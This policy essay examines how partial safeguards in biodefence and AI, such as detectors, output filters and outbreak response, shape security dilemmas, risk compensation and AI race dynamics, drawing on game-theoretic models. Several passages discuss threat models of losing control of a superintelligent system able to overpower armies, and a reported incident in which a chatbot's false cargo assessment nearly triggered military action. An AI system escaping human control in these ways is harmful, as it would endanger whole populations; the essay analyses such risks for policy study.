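Koblentz (2004) argues in *Pathogens as Weapons* that the capabilities needed to develop, make and test biological weapons are "virtually identical" to those used in defensive programmes and ordinary civilian industry. Inspectors would find little that only a weapons programme needs. A modern weapons programme doesn't require large dedicated factories or stockpiles of filled bombs, and handling dangerous pathogens or spraying them in a test chamber can be part of weapons or defensive work.

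Defenders also have a reason to copy attackers. Most vaccines and detectors work against one agent, so a defender has to know in advance which agents an enemy has chosen. Koblentz estimated that developing a new vaccine takes eight to ten years, while turning a pathogen into a weapon takes two or three. A defender that waits for proof of the threat will be years late, but starting earlier may lead it to make the agents in its own laboratory. The Biological Weapons Convention allows work for protective purposes but does not define those purposes, and it has no verification system.

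Secrecy makes this harder to interpret. Koblentz expects some governments to plan for the worst case when they lack reliable intelligence. During the Second World War, Hitler had forbidden the development of biological weapons and Germany did very little offensive research. The Allies didn't know this and, fearing a German programme, started crash programmes that included offensive weapons. The United States has both underestimated and overestimated Iraq's programme. It missed Iraq's main production plant before the 1991 Gulf War, and before the 2003 invasion it believed Iraq had an active programme larger than the earlier one.

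Secrecy can even make an honest leader's promises unreliable. In May 1990 the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, secretly ordered an end to research, development and testing at Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that developed biological weapons. Its head, General Yury Kalinin, had a loophole added to the decree to preserve the funding, then withheld the decree from his institute directors. If Gorbachev had told Washington that the work was over, he might have believed it. On a smaller scale, scientists at the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) kept a stock of toxins that President Nixon had ordered destroyed.

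### Three secret projects

The American biodefence programme shows how defensive work can drift towards work that alarms other countries. Nixon ended the US biological weapons programme in 1969, but the order implementing his decision still allowed research into offensive methods where defenders needed it. According to Tucker's *Biological Threat Assessment*, guidelines issued in 1975 permitted studies of American vulnerability but did not authorise scientists to create new pathogens or weapon designs to assess threats. For about twenty years the programme was fairly open, with unclassified threat studies and detailed annual reports to Congress.

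As officials became more worried about terrorism in the late 1990s, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies began secret studies that Tucker says clearly exceeded the guidelines. The New York Times revealed three of them on 4 September 2001. In Project Jefferson, the Defense Intelligence Agency planned to reproduce a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had genetically modified, to find out whether the American vaccine worked against it. In Project Clear Vision, a CIA contractor rebuilt and tested a small Soviet-designed bomb for spreading germs. In Project Bacchus, a Pentagon agency built a mock weapons plant from equipment that anyone could buy, to see whether terrorists could do the same.

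All three projects had a plausible defensive purpose, and the Bush administration argued that this made them legal. Several international lawyers disagreed about the bomb. The treaty lets a country keep germs for protective purposes, but they read its ban on delivery devices as having no such exception, because otherwise a country could collect every part of a weapon and claim it was for research.

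The United States had also left the projects out of the annual declarations that treaty members make to reassure one another, though it had long held up its own declarations as a model. Tucker thinks that if Iran had secretly carried out the same three projects, the United States would almost certainly have accused it of breaking the treaty.

After the terrorist attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed, annual US federal spending on civilian biodefence rose from $414 million to a requested $7.6 billion for 2005, and the government set up a centre in Maryland to study future threats. Colonel Gerald Parker, an official responsible for the work, said the centre's scientists would not make pathogens more dangerous just to see what was possible, but might have to if good intelligence suggested that somebody else already had. Tucker describes the result as a "biological security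 dilemma", in which rivals judge a country's capability because they can't judge its intent, and may begin similar work in case they fall behind. *United States biodefense international law and the problem of intent* goes further and concludes that such projects make biological attacks more likely, because they weaken the international norm against deliberately causing disease.

But Tucker's account provides much stronger evidence of suspicion than of an arms race. He predicts that rivals may respond, but does not identify a country that started a weapons programme because of the three projects. The Soviet Union provides stronger evidence that a false belief about a rival can lead a state to produce weapons. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that the historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas concluded that Soviet officials appear to have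 increased production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly thought the United States was doing the same.

American intelligence had encouraged the mistake by feeding the Soviet Union false stories in the late 1960s about a secret American weapons programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* gives the historians' more cautious view that the stories may have strengthened a belief Soviet leaders already held. The two countries then negotiated a treaty without on-site inspections, so the Soviet Union could not check by inspecting American sites. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014) dates the Soviet leadership's approval of a massive expansion of its own programme to the end of 1971, a few months before the treaty opened for signature.

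This case involved a belief in secret weapons, not a misreading of vaccines, and deliberate deception helped create that belief. It therefore supports only one part of the argument, that a government unable to check may assume the worst and build weapons in response. It does not show how often honest defensive work leads to the same result.

Some accusations are also insincere. Russia has accused public-health laboratories in former Soviet states of weapons work. Most of these laboratories were part of the Soviet weapons programme until an American-funded scheme helped convert them into central laboratories for disease control. *Russian disinformation related to biological weapons, 1998-2021* (2021) says there can be little question that the Russian government knows the charges are false. A government that wants a grievance can accuse almost any laboratory, so its protests are poor evidence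 of what it fears.

### When suspicion is reasonable

In December 2002 the United States announced plans to vaccinate nearly a million soldiers and health workers against smallpox, as it prepared for war with Iraq. By late 2003 it had vaccinated more than 500,000 military personnel. Koblentz gives this as an example of a country limiting the damage from weapons it expects to face. But an Iraqi officer who took the vaccinations as a sign of a coming invasion would have been right.

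A protective measure is a stronger sign of a planned attack if governments rarely take it otherwise. Suppose a rival puts the chance of an attack at 10 per cent, and thinks a government is twice as likely to carry out mass vaccination if it is planning an attack as if it is not. Seeing the vaccinations should raise the rival's estimate to about 18 per cent. If the government vaccinates its soldiers every year whether or not it plans to attack, the rival learns nothing about its plans from the vaccinations. A government therefore alarms its rivals less if it keeps protection in place all the time than if it introduces it in a crisis.

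### Models for selected users

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic offered safeguarded versions of their strongest models widely, and fuller capabilities only to selected users. They did this to keep dangerous abilities away from criminals and terrorists while letting trusted people use them. But from another country's perspective, the arrangement gives some organisations in the United States an ability that foreigners can neither use nor measure. Anyone who can buy access to the public model can find out roughly what it can do, but foreigners have to rely on what others say about the fuller version.

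A similar problem arose in biodefence after 2001, when the United States tried to prevent the theft of dangerous pathogens by tightening laboratory security. Tucker found that the new rules also made the work less transparent, just when other countries needed reassurance about it. Like those rules, restricted release has a sound purpose but can still make a country's intentions harder to judge.

According to the analysis in The National Interest, private companies developed more than 90 per cent of the most notable advanced models in 2025, which already made it difficult to judge a country's overall AI capability. If the restricted ability is finding software flaws, how it is used depends largely on who the selected users are. A bank would use it to repair its own systems, while an intelligence agency might use it to break into someone else's. Both start by finding the flaw, so an outsider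 who sees only that step can't tell whether the purpose is repair or attack.

A rival might therefore assume the worst about the list of users, especially if the list is secret. This is an inference from biodefence, and it does not describe how Beijing or any other government has reacted. Opening the full capability to everybody would end the uncertainty about who has access, but it would also give the capability to the people the restriction is meant to stop. Even a longer list would give more insiders the chance to leak the capability, and Tucker thought that pathogens were more likely to leak through trusted insiders than through outsiders breaking in.

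### Why most alarms are false

A state can also misread its own detection system. Suppose a detector catches 99 per cent of attacks and wrongly sounds for 1 per cent of harmless events, and that one event in 10,000 is an attack. An event might be a strange login on a power company's network or a cluster of fevers. In a million events, the detector would produce these results:

| | Attack | Harmless event |
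|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 99 | 9,999 |
| No alarm | 1 | 989,901 |

There would be 10,098 alarms, of which 99, or about 1 per cent, would be real. Catching every attack would barely raise that share, because nearly all the alarms come from harmless events. Cutting the false-alarm rate to one in 10,000 would make roughly half the alarms real.

The leader in the earlier example would strike first only if she thought the chance of an enemy attack was above 60 per cent. An alarm that is right 1 per cent of the time should leave her estimate far below that threshold, but she would go well over it if she mistook "99 per cent sensitivity" for a 99 per cent chance of attack.

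Real attacks are more common in a crisis, so an alarm is more likely to be real if the false-alarm rate stays the same. If one event in 100 were an attack, half the alarms would be real. However, a crisis also produces more innocent activity that looks suspicious, such as emergency repairs and troop movements. If this raised the false-alarm rate to 10 per cent, only 9 per cent of the alarms would be real.

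Even a leader who understands these figures may decide to act. In 1998 the United States fired cruise missiles at a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan that officials believed was linked to chemical weapons for al-Qaeda. According to Koblentz, some people in the administration had doubts about the intelligence and the legal case. But the national security adviser, Sandy Berger, asked what they would say if they held back and nerve gas was then released in the New York subway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ignoring a real threat does 1,000 units of harm and a raid does 5. A 1 per cent chance that the threat is real then makes the raid look worthwhile, even though 99 raids out of 100 would hit the wrong target. A raid on a nuclear-armed country could do much more harm, but this weakens the case for the raid only if leaders take it into account.

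### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces came close to acting on a false intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) disclosed the episode for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* reports that four sources told CNN the military moved to intercept the ship, two said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said aircraft were already in the air. Officials called off the operation shortly before it was due to begin, after looking more closely at the intelligence.

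The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot to assess information about a ship's manifest. The analyst gave it a mixture of classified signals intelligence and public information, and the chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear components. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into an intelligence report, which one source said "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the cargo was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The account rests on unnamed sources, and neither the Pentagon nor the command responded to CNN.

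Other accounts of the incident contain errors. Al Bayan's summary dates it to 26 September, eight days after CNN reported it. An editorial in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, said that an automated military surveillance platform had misidentified a container ship. In the fuller accounts, the chatbot misidentified the cargo, and people decided how to respond. The editorial argued from this case that such false alarms could push nuclear-armed rivals towards a confrontation that neither intended.

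Although the chatbot was not a safeguard against AI-enabled catastrophe, looking for nuclear parts among ordinary cargo has the same base-rate problem as looking for an engineered virus among ordinary outbreaks, because both are very rare. The second use of AI probably made matters worse, because it did not test whether the weak finding was true, yet put it into the standard form that officers were used to trusting.

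### How detection can correct a mistake

Detection can also reassure a frightened government. In the table, the detector misses one attack in a million events, so when it raises no alarm, the chance that an event is an attack falls from one in 10,000 to about one in 990,000. The absence of an alarm is therefore far more reliable than an alarm. Koblentz argues that timely, reliable intelligence helps governments choose a proportionate response and makes counterproductive ones less likely. If the Allies had known about Hitler's ban, they would have had much less reason to rush to develop biological weapons.

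This reassurance is weaker against a careful enemy. If an attacker has learned to get past the detector half the time, the absence of an alarm lowers the estimated chance of an attack only from one in 10,000 to about one in 20,000. A government that knows this may stay frightened even when its sensors detect nothing.

A second check can make an unreliable alarm more trustworthy if it is independent of the first. In the example, a second alarm from an independent detector with the same error rates would raise the chance that the threat is real from 1 per cent to about 50 per cent, and a third would raise it to 99 per cent. But if the second detector repeated half of the first detector's false alarms, the chance after two alarms would be only about 2 per cent. Asking a similar model to review the first model's answer may therefore add very little. It is more useful to have a person go back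 to the manifest, or to phone the other government if a hotline exists.

The check also has to come before the response. American officers had time to re-examine the report about the ship because boarding a vessel takes preparation. A system that automatically disabled a foreign server whenever an alarm sounded would leave no time for a check. A false alarm does little harm if it leads first to a laboratory test, or to the owner isolating its own network.

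How a rival interprets the system depends mostly on where it operates and how much outsiders can see. Tucker wanted the United States to declare all its biodefence projects, including the classified ones, and to leave out only the technical details that might help an attacker. These declarations would give an honest analyst in Moscow or Beijing something to check, though they would not convince a government determined to make accusations. A laboratory in Ohio that tests sewage for new viruses and publishes the results is hard to mistake for preparation for an attack, but secret software inside a Chinese telephone network would look like it even if its owners used it only to detect attacks.

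## Do safeguards encourage governments to take greater risks?

A safeguard can also change how its owner behaves. Risk compensation occurs when people respond to a safer activity by doing more of it or doing it less carefully. According to Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, this usually offsets some but not all of the benefit of safety equipment such as seat belts and bicycle helmets. The group expects a bigger effect in AI, because competing companies can give up added safety to outpace their rivals.

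Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, distinguish risk compensation from moral hazard, in which people take risks because somebody else will bear the harm. A government that hurries its AI programme because it trusts its own outbreak teams is engaging in risk compensation. The main models of hurried AI programmes don't include outbreak teams or output filters, so applying them to partial safeguards requires inference.

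### A race in which caution costs time

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the simplest model, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score finishes first. That team's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

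A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety level by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But there was already a 1/n chance that it would win, where n is the number of teams, and in that case the cut only adds risk, at a cost of ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

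s = µ / (e × n)

or at total safety if this comes to more than 1. With µ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams it is 80 per cent. If enmity fell to 0.5, two teams would take every precaution.

Knowing more makes the teams less careful. This table uses the paper's formulas with µ = 2 and e = 1.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
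|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak cuts corners to make up for it, and a leading team that can see a rival close behind cuts corners to stay ahead. The order of the last two rows can change, however. Armstrong and colleagues find that when enmity is low and cutting corners greatly improves a team's chance of winning, it can be safer for every team to know all the teams' strengths than to know only its own.

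A later model is more favourable to openness. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) find that a race is less risky when states know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own, unless a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, but drastically reduce safety to win when they learn they are close. A detection system that revealed how advanced each country's AI was could therefore calm a race or speed it up.

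### Adding a response team

A response team that halves the harm from a disaster makes the disaster look less bad compared with losing the race. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, this affects the racing teams' choices in the same way as doubling e. The table shows the effect for two teams with µ = 0.2, where neither team knows its own capability or the other's, and the harm from an unprotected disaster is set at 100.

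| Harm if a disaster happens | Chance, mild rivals (e = 0.1) | Expected harm, mild rivals | Chance, hostile rivals (e = 0.2) | Expected harm, hostile rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (no response team) | 0% | 0 | 50% | 50 |
| 50 | 50% | 25 | 75% | 37.5 |
| 25 | 75% | 19 | 87.5% | 22 |

The mild rivals took every precaution only because a disaster would have been so bad. Either response team leaves them worse off than having none, and the weaker team leaves them worse off than the stronger one. The hostile rivals were already careless, so a response team lowers the expected harm even though it makes a disaster more likely.

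For mild rivals, expected harm is greatest at an intermediate level of protection, as with missile defence. But the cause is different, because no state gains from attacking first in this case. The result also depends on assuming that the response team does nothing to make losing the race less bad.

### When safer technology backfires

Stafford and colleagues model two states that learn about a dangerous military technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The most capable version gives it the best chance of winning but the highest chance of a disaster that harms both states. States have a reason to wait because a state that reaches the third and highest level of knowledge can deploy the technology without risk.

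In one of their examples, losing the race is 0.3 times as bad as a disaster, and the weaker version has a 5 per cent chance of causing one each time a state deploys it. One state starts ahead. If the most capable version has more than about a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the two states can settle on waiting, and use only the weaker version if the trailing state catches up. Between about 17 and 20 per cent, the trailing state still waits, but both use the most capable version if it catches up. Below 17 per cent, both use the most capable version at every stage.

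Other values in the example show that reducing the risk per use can make disaster more likely overall. At a risk of 22 per cent per use, the states hold back, and the chance that the race ever ends in disaster is about 4 per cent. If researchers cut the risk per use to 16 per cent, the overall chance rises to about 17 per cent. Even a cut to 5 per cent, the lowest value the example allows, leaves the overall chance slightly above 5 per cent.

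Safer technology lowers the total risk if the states were already using their most capable version at every stage. This is more likely when enmity is high, so safety research reduces risk more reliably between bitter enemies than between moderate rivals who had been holding back. Stafford and colleagues give fully autonomous weapons as an example of holding back. The major powers had refrained from fielding these weapons for fear of terrible mistakes, and a partial improvement might persuade governments that the weapons were safe enough to use.

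The draft is marked as preliminary, and some of the same researchers worked on a related model that gives less reason for alarm. Modeling Cooperation describes that model, in which companies choose between safety and performance. Competition can cancel the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough if companies still have room to improve performance. If they are already close to the practical limit, they cannot trade the safety gain for more performance, so the technology becomes safer. Modeling Cooperation says a safety improvement could even raise total risk, but considers this highly unlikely in practice because it requires two restrictive assumptions: that the improvement works at every level of performance, and that a particular formula determines who wins.

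Safeguards therefore seem more likely to lose some of their benefit to competition than to make matters worse. Output filters are the clearest case. A filter makes a given model safer to release, and the developer may respond by releasing a stronger one. The safeguarded models that OpenAI and Anthropic offered widely in 2026 fit this pattern, but that does not show that total risk rose.

Protection could also affect a state that is behind. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard facing a moderate rival leaves a risky technology alone unless it catches up, but gambles on it if its rivals are very hostile and it is fairly capable. In the simulated race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind drove them towards the unsafe option. But the participants were risking their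 own losses rather than a shared disaster, and none of them was responsible for a country.

### Racing at a loss

One might expect a large enough disaster to frighten everybody into stopping. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it won't if the disaster would hit both sides equally. Suppose that controlling AGI is worth V, deploying it costs I, and it turns out to be safe with probability π. If it is not safe, each side loses D. The winner takes everything, so the expected values are:

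Deploy first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Come second: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster is the same in both lines, so going first is better whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is. With V = 60, D = 100, I = 10 and π = 0.5, the side that deploys first expects −30 and the side that deploys second expects −50. Each side prefers to deploy, even though it expects a net loss from doing so. If D were 1,000, the figures would be −480 and −500, and the advantage of going first would still be 20.

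Tan calls the range of values where this happens the "suicide region". In the example, it runs from V = 20 to V = 120, and raising D to 1,000 extends it to V = 1,020. Nuclear deterrence works differently because a side that waits can expect to survive, so a more destructive war gives it a stronger reason not to attack.

The example leaves out the outcome where neither side deploys, which would be worth 0 to each, better than −30. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will keep going. He contrasts this with a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which two states choose whether to race at all, and restraint can last if the harm from misaligned AI outweighs the advantage of going first.

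Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, describes a recent model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms face a common disaster. In that model, a low risk of disaster can sustain perpetual racing, while a high risk rules it out. If governments behave like those firms, a safeguard that makes the risk tolerable could prolong a race that fear would otherwise have ended.

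If Tan is right, however, a response team that reduces D would reduce the losses without making anybody race faster. A safeguard that raises π would make a side less likely to cause a disaster, but the side would also deploy at a lower value of V. Raising π from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers that value from 20 to 12.5.

Tan also considers a state that thinks it is more careful than its rival. This belief gives it an additional incentive to go first, equal to D multiplied by the difference between the two probabilities of safety. If the state puts its own probability of safety at 60 per cent and its rival's at 50 per cent, the additional incentive is 10 when D is 100. Safeguards could encourage this belief if the state that owns them trusts them more than others do.

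### Does racing defeat itself?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that racing to build superintelligence is a bad choice even for the likely winner, if the assumptions of people who want the United States to race are true. They assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and put their own survival first.

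The AI race could provoke a preventive attack. If nobody attacks, the winner still has to control a system that can overpower any army, including its own, and the race will have left little time to learn how. If it does control the system, the few people in charge could use it to overpower their own country's democratic institutions. All three dangers depend on the assumption that the technology is powerful enough to be worth racing for.

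One paper compares rival states' choice between restraint and racing to a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back if the other does. In the paper's illustrative figures, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Holding back is then the better choice for a state that thinks there is more than an 11 per cent chance that its rival will do the same.

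The case for racing usually assumes a prisoner's dilemma. In the version Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe in *Against racing to AGI*, each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each side therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does. They reject this model because racing adds several separate catastrophic risks and may not bring complete domination. They also think a government can influence whether its rival races. They accept that racing may be justified against an opponent that is certain to race, but think it implausible that any government could be certain of this.

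The two sides disagree mainly about whether racing alone is better or worse than mutual restraint. That depends on how bad the dangers of racing are, some of which partial safeguards are meant to reduce.

### If only one side could survive

In Katzke and Futerman's figures, a state's payoff is 2 from racing alone and 1 from a mutual race. Suppose that safeguards raise these payoffs for one state to 8 and 5, which are invented values. That state would now need to be more than 71 per cent sure of its rival's restraint before holding back itself. If its payoff from racing alone rose above 10, it would do better to race even if it were certain of its rival's restraint, and the trust dilemma would have become a prisoner's dilemma for that state.

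Risk compensation has a political version. Two hostile governments still share an interest in preventing an AI disaster that would hurt them both. If one believes that it could survive such a disaster and its rival could not, it has less to gain from an agreement. The rival may then suspect it of using any talks to gain time.

Katzke and Futerman note that Chinese strategists emphasise mutual vulnerability between the powers when they discuss strategic stability. That discussion concerns nuclear weapons, and it is an inference that unequal protection against AI disasters would cause similar trouble. Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. A government that regards Chinese dominance as no better than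 extinction would build it. If safeguards cut the chance of losing control to 2 per cent, the same government would build it even if it put the chance of a Chinese superintelligence at only 5 per cent.

The argument that safeguards encourage risk-taking applies only to certain disasters. Vaccines and spare power stations could help a country survive an engineered epidemic or a large cyberattack. They would be of little use against an uncontrolled AI system that could defeat every army, so the shared danger would remain. The argument also depends on governments trusting their safeguards, and a state with partial protection still has a great deal to lose.

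Safeguards could also make it less risky for a government to hold back. A government may race because it fears what a rival would do with a lead. If its networks and hospitals could withstand much of what the rival might do, it would have less to fear from coming second. In the example, suppose the same safeguards also raise the state's payoff from holding back while its rival races, from 0 to 4. The confidence it needs to hold back then falls from 71 per cent to 33 per cent, which is still more than the 11 per cent it needed with no safeguards.

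The same reasoning applies to the model of Armstrong and colleagues. If a response team halves both the harm from losing the race and the harm from a disaster, the competing teams take the same precautions as before, and each disaster does half the damage. If it reduces the harm from losing by more than half, they become more careful. Whether a safeguard encourages recklessness therefore depends on which of the two harms it reduces more. Defences against a rival's cyberattacks mainly reduce the harm from losing, whereas a team that shuts down runaway AI mainly reduces the harm from a country's own mistakes.

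Safety research can encourage restraint more directly. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers may sometimes do more good by making a less powerful version of a technology safer, so that states choose it over the riskier one. A government that can get most of what it wants from a modest, well-tested system gives up less by waiting to use a more powerful one.

It also helps if rivals can see each other's restraint. In Tan's account, a leading state that can verify that its rival is far from deploying AGI has time to put safety first. But the same monitoring could make the race more dangerous near its end, because a state that sees its rival about to succeed might rush to deploy an unsafe system. Tan therefore wants states to combine verification with an agreement to share the benefits.

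### The evidence from 2026

In 2026 some AI developers paused part of their work after safety incidents, while the US government rejected a general slowdown. The pauses show that competition does not always prevent restraint. But a developer loses little of its lead in a short pause, and these pauses do not show whether the same company would stop for a year while a rival continued.

The pauses are also compatible with both views of safeguards. When a developer stops to add protection and then resumes, this may be because safeguards and restraint go together. It could equally be because developers hold back only while they distrust their safeguards, in which case better ones would have let them carry on. Researchers would need to compare developers that faced similar competition but had different levels of protection to distinguish between these explanations. Even then, the results might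 not apply to governments, which worry about military defeat as well as lost customers.

The government's refusal is also hard to interpret. Officials might reject a slowdown because safeguards make them feel protected, which would be risk compensation. But they might also reject it because they fear China, want economic growth, or think the danger is exaggerated, none of which has to do with safeguards.

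The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, illustrates the difference between making AI safer and slowing its development. According to Gan, the accord commits the companies to four layers of safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no speed limit on development. In his model, it would not slow the race because each company would gain as much as before from moving faster.

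Gan's model describes a period in which AI goes from automating the work of machine-learning engineers to surpassing human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing companies complete this transition in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common rule on how much computing power they use for research would lengthen the transition to 69 months and lower the chance of catastrophe to about 4 per cent. If every company instead kept racing but raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the chance would fall only to about 54 per cent. When one company slows down by itself, its rivals also slow down, but by less.

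These figures are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and set the strength of the competition so that the companies would race at that speed. He also fixed the amount of safety work, so the model cannot show whether companies would respond to better safeguards by going faster. It suggests that audits could make a race considerably less dangerous without slowing it, but it does not show whether audits would lead the companies or their governments to take greater risks.

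## How could partial safeguards make war less likely?

Safeguards can also remove reasons to fight. An attack that will probably fail is less tempting, as biosecurity researchers have argued about AI-enabled attacks. Three other arguments rest mostly on inference from what the safeguards do. A government that can find out who caused a disaster is less likely to blame the wrong country, a state that could survive a rival's AI accident has less reason to bomb the rival's project, and some safeguards protect people on both sides of a dispute.

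### An attack that will probably fail

Deterrence by denial has been an implicit part of American biodefence for decades, according to an essay in War on the Rocks, although no government document had formally set it out. The essay urged the Pentagon to make mass biological attacks "so ineffective as to be futile", and argued that the parts of a system for recognising and stopping outbreaks were visible during the COVID-19 pandemic, though governments used them imperfectly.

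RAND (2026) sets out nine biosecurity measures for the AI era. Three aim to deter attackers: early warning, rapid outbreak response, and attribution, which means working out who was responsible. The others restrict access or detect misuse. A lack of materials or information may stop a lone individual, but a state is harder to block. Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, which reprints the RAND report's main findings, warns that state actors might be immune to access controls altogether. To be deterred, states have to expect that an attack would do them more harm or achieve less.

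The table gives invented chances that an attacker who is able to make a weapon gets past each measure.

| | Output filter | DNA screening | Monitoring of model use | Outbreak response | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual using a company's model | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.07 |
| Individual running an unfiltered model at home | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| State with its own models and laboratories | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

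Four weak measures stop 93 per cent of the attacks in the first row, but only the outbreak response has any effect against a state. Suppose a state's attack has a 50 per cent chance of spreading the disease, which would gain the state 100. Preparing the attack would use up 10, and there is a 30 per cent chance that the state is caught and loses 100 to retaliation. Its expected gain is 50 − 10 − 30 = 10, so it attacks. If better response cut the chance of success to 30 per cent, the state would expect to lose 10. Raising the chance of catching it to 50 per cent instead would have the same effect, so denial and punishment can substitute for each other in this example.

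*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) argues that denial and punishment are increasingly insufficient against biological threats, because more and more people can acquire the means to attack. It proposes reducing an adversary's confidence that an attack would succeed, spread or bring a strategic advantage. Much of this is itself a form of denial. The framework's main addition is to cover a longer period, from prevention to long-term recovery, so that even a successful attack gains the attacker less.

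DiEuliis and Giordano (2026) are more critical. In *Defining the Palette of Biodeterrence*, written for the US National Defense University, they call denial essential but reactive. Detectors may miss a new agent, and medicines take time to develop, make and distribute. Meanwhile, the armed forces and the country could be badly weakened. That delay may be all a state attacker needs, for example if it wants to weaken a garrison for two weeks before an invasion and a vaccine would arrive three months later.

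How serious this problem is depends on how new the biological agent can be. War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* argues that AI can already help moderately skilled people alter existing viruses to infect humans or resist drugs, but cannot invent a virus from scratch. If so, defence mostly means preparing for pandemics of known viruses, and governments can do much of that in advance. This limit may not last. RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI models designed entirely new viruses, though these infect bacteria, not people.

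DiEuliis and Giordano propose interfering with rivals' weapons programmes through export controls, sanctions, interception of materials and cyber operations. They acknowledge that this could drive the work further into hiding or hold up useful research. It could also start the kind of confrontation deterrence is supposed to prevent. Vaccine institutes and weapons laboratories use much of the same equipment, so a government whose vaccine institute suffered a cyberattack might conclude that someone was trying to leave its population defenceless. A country with strong medical defences would have less need to risk such a confrontation by interfering with rivals' programmes.

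Like the car thief in Swan's comparison, an attacker can also respond to denial by choosing another target. If the United States protected only itself, an enemy might infect a less protected ally, and the United States could be drawn into the war anyway. Wider protection would leave fewer easy targets.

Deterrence also depends on what attackers believe. A hostile government might conclude from the COVID-19 pandemic that vaccines arrive quickly, or that rich countries cannot control an outbreak even when they try hard. RAND's strategy concerns events at least ten times as large as that pandemic, which killed about 7 million people by the confirmed count. There is little evidence that preparedness has ever stopped an attack, partly because a government or group that abandons a secret plan has no reason to announce it.

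Denial probably does more to prevent biological attacks than war in general, because a state that wants to fight has other weapons. But few states rely on disease to deter their enemies, so defences against it, unlike missile interceptors, take away little that a rival needs for its own security.

### Wars that a third party starts

A catalytic war is one that a third party or an accident starts between two states that did not intend to fight. The term comes from Cold War strategy, and Schelling had this danger in mind when he wrote that enemies share an interest in not being drawn into war by someone else.

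If a small group released an engineered pathogen in one country, the government might suspect its main rival and retaliate before its scientists had finished their work. The rival, knowing it had done nothing, would see an unprovoked attack and might reply in kind. Neither government would have acted irrationally given what it knew.

Safeguards can interrupt this at several points. Suppose that over twenty years there are four incidents that one state might blame on another. In each, the victim has a 25 per cent chance of blaming the wrong state, and a mistaken victim has a 10 per cent chance of attacking before learning the truth. The expected number of catalytic wars is 4 × 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.1. If filters and DNA screening halve the number of incidents, better attribution halves the chance of a mistake, and outbreak teams keep deaths low enough to halve the chance of a hasty attack, the expected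 number falls to 0.0125.

Suppose three mediocre safeguards each halve the danger. If their effects are independent, together they remove seven-eighths of it. Unlike partial missile defence, partial protection against terrorists does not make relations between rival states less stable, because stopping a terrorist does not weaken a rival's ability to retaliate. This is the clearest reason to think that partial protection can be much better than none.

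Attribution is harder to do partially. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want the United States to be able to determine quickly whether an outbreak is natural, accidental or deliberate, and where it came from. One of the tools they would put into regular use is FELIX (Finding Engineering-Linked Indicators), an American intelligence research programme that looks for signs that someone has engineered an organism.

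A laboratory test can show that a disease was engineered without showing who made it. If an outbreak began near a naval base, officials might at first put the chance of a natural cause at 70 per cent, of a terrorist group at 20 per cent and of the rival state at 10 per cent. Clear signs of engineering would then rule out a natural cause. With no other evidence, the chance that the rival was responsible would rise from 10 to 33 per cent, so an accurate test would have made war more likely.

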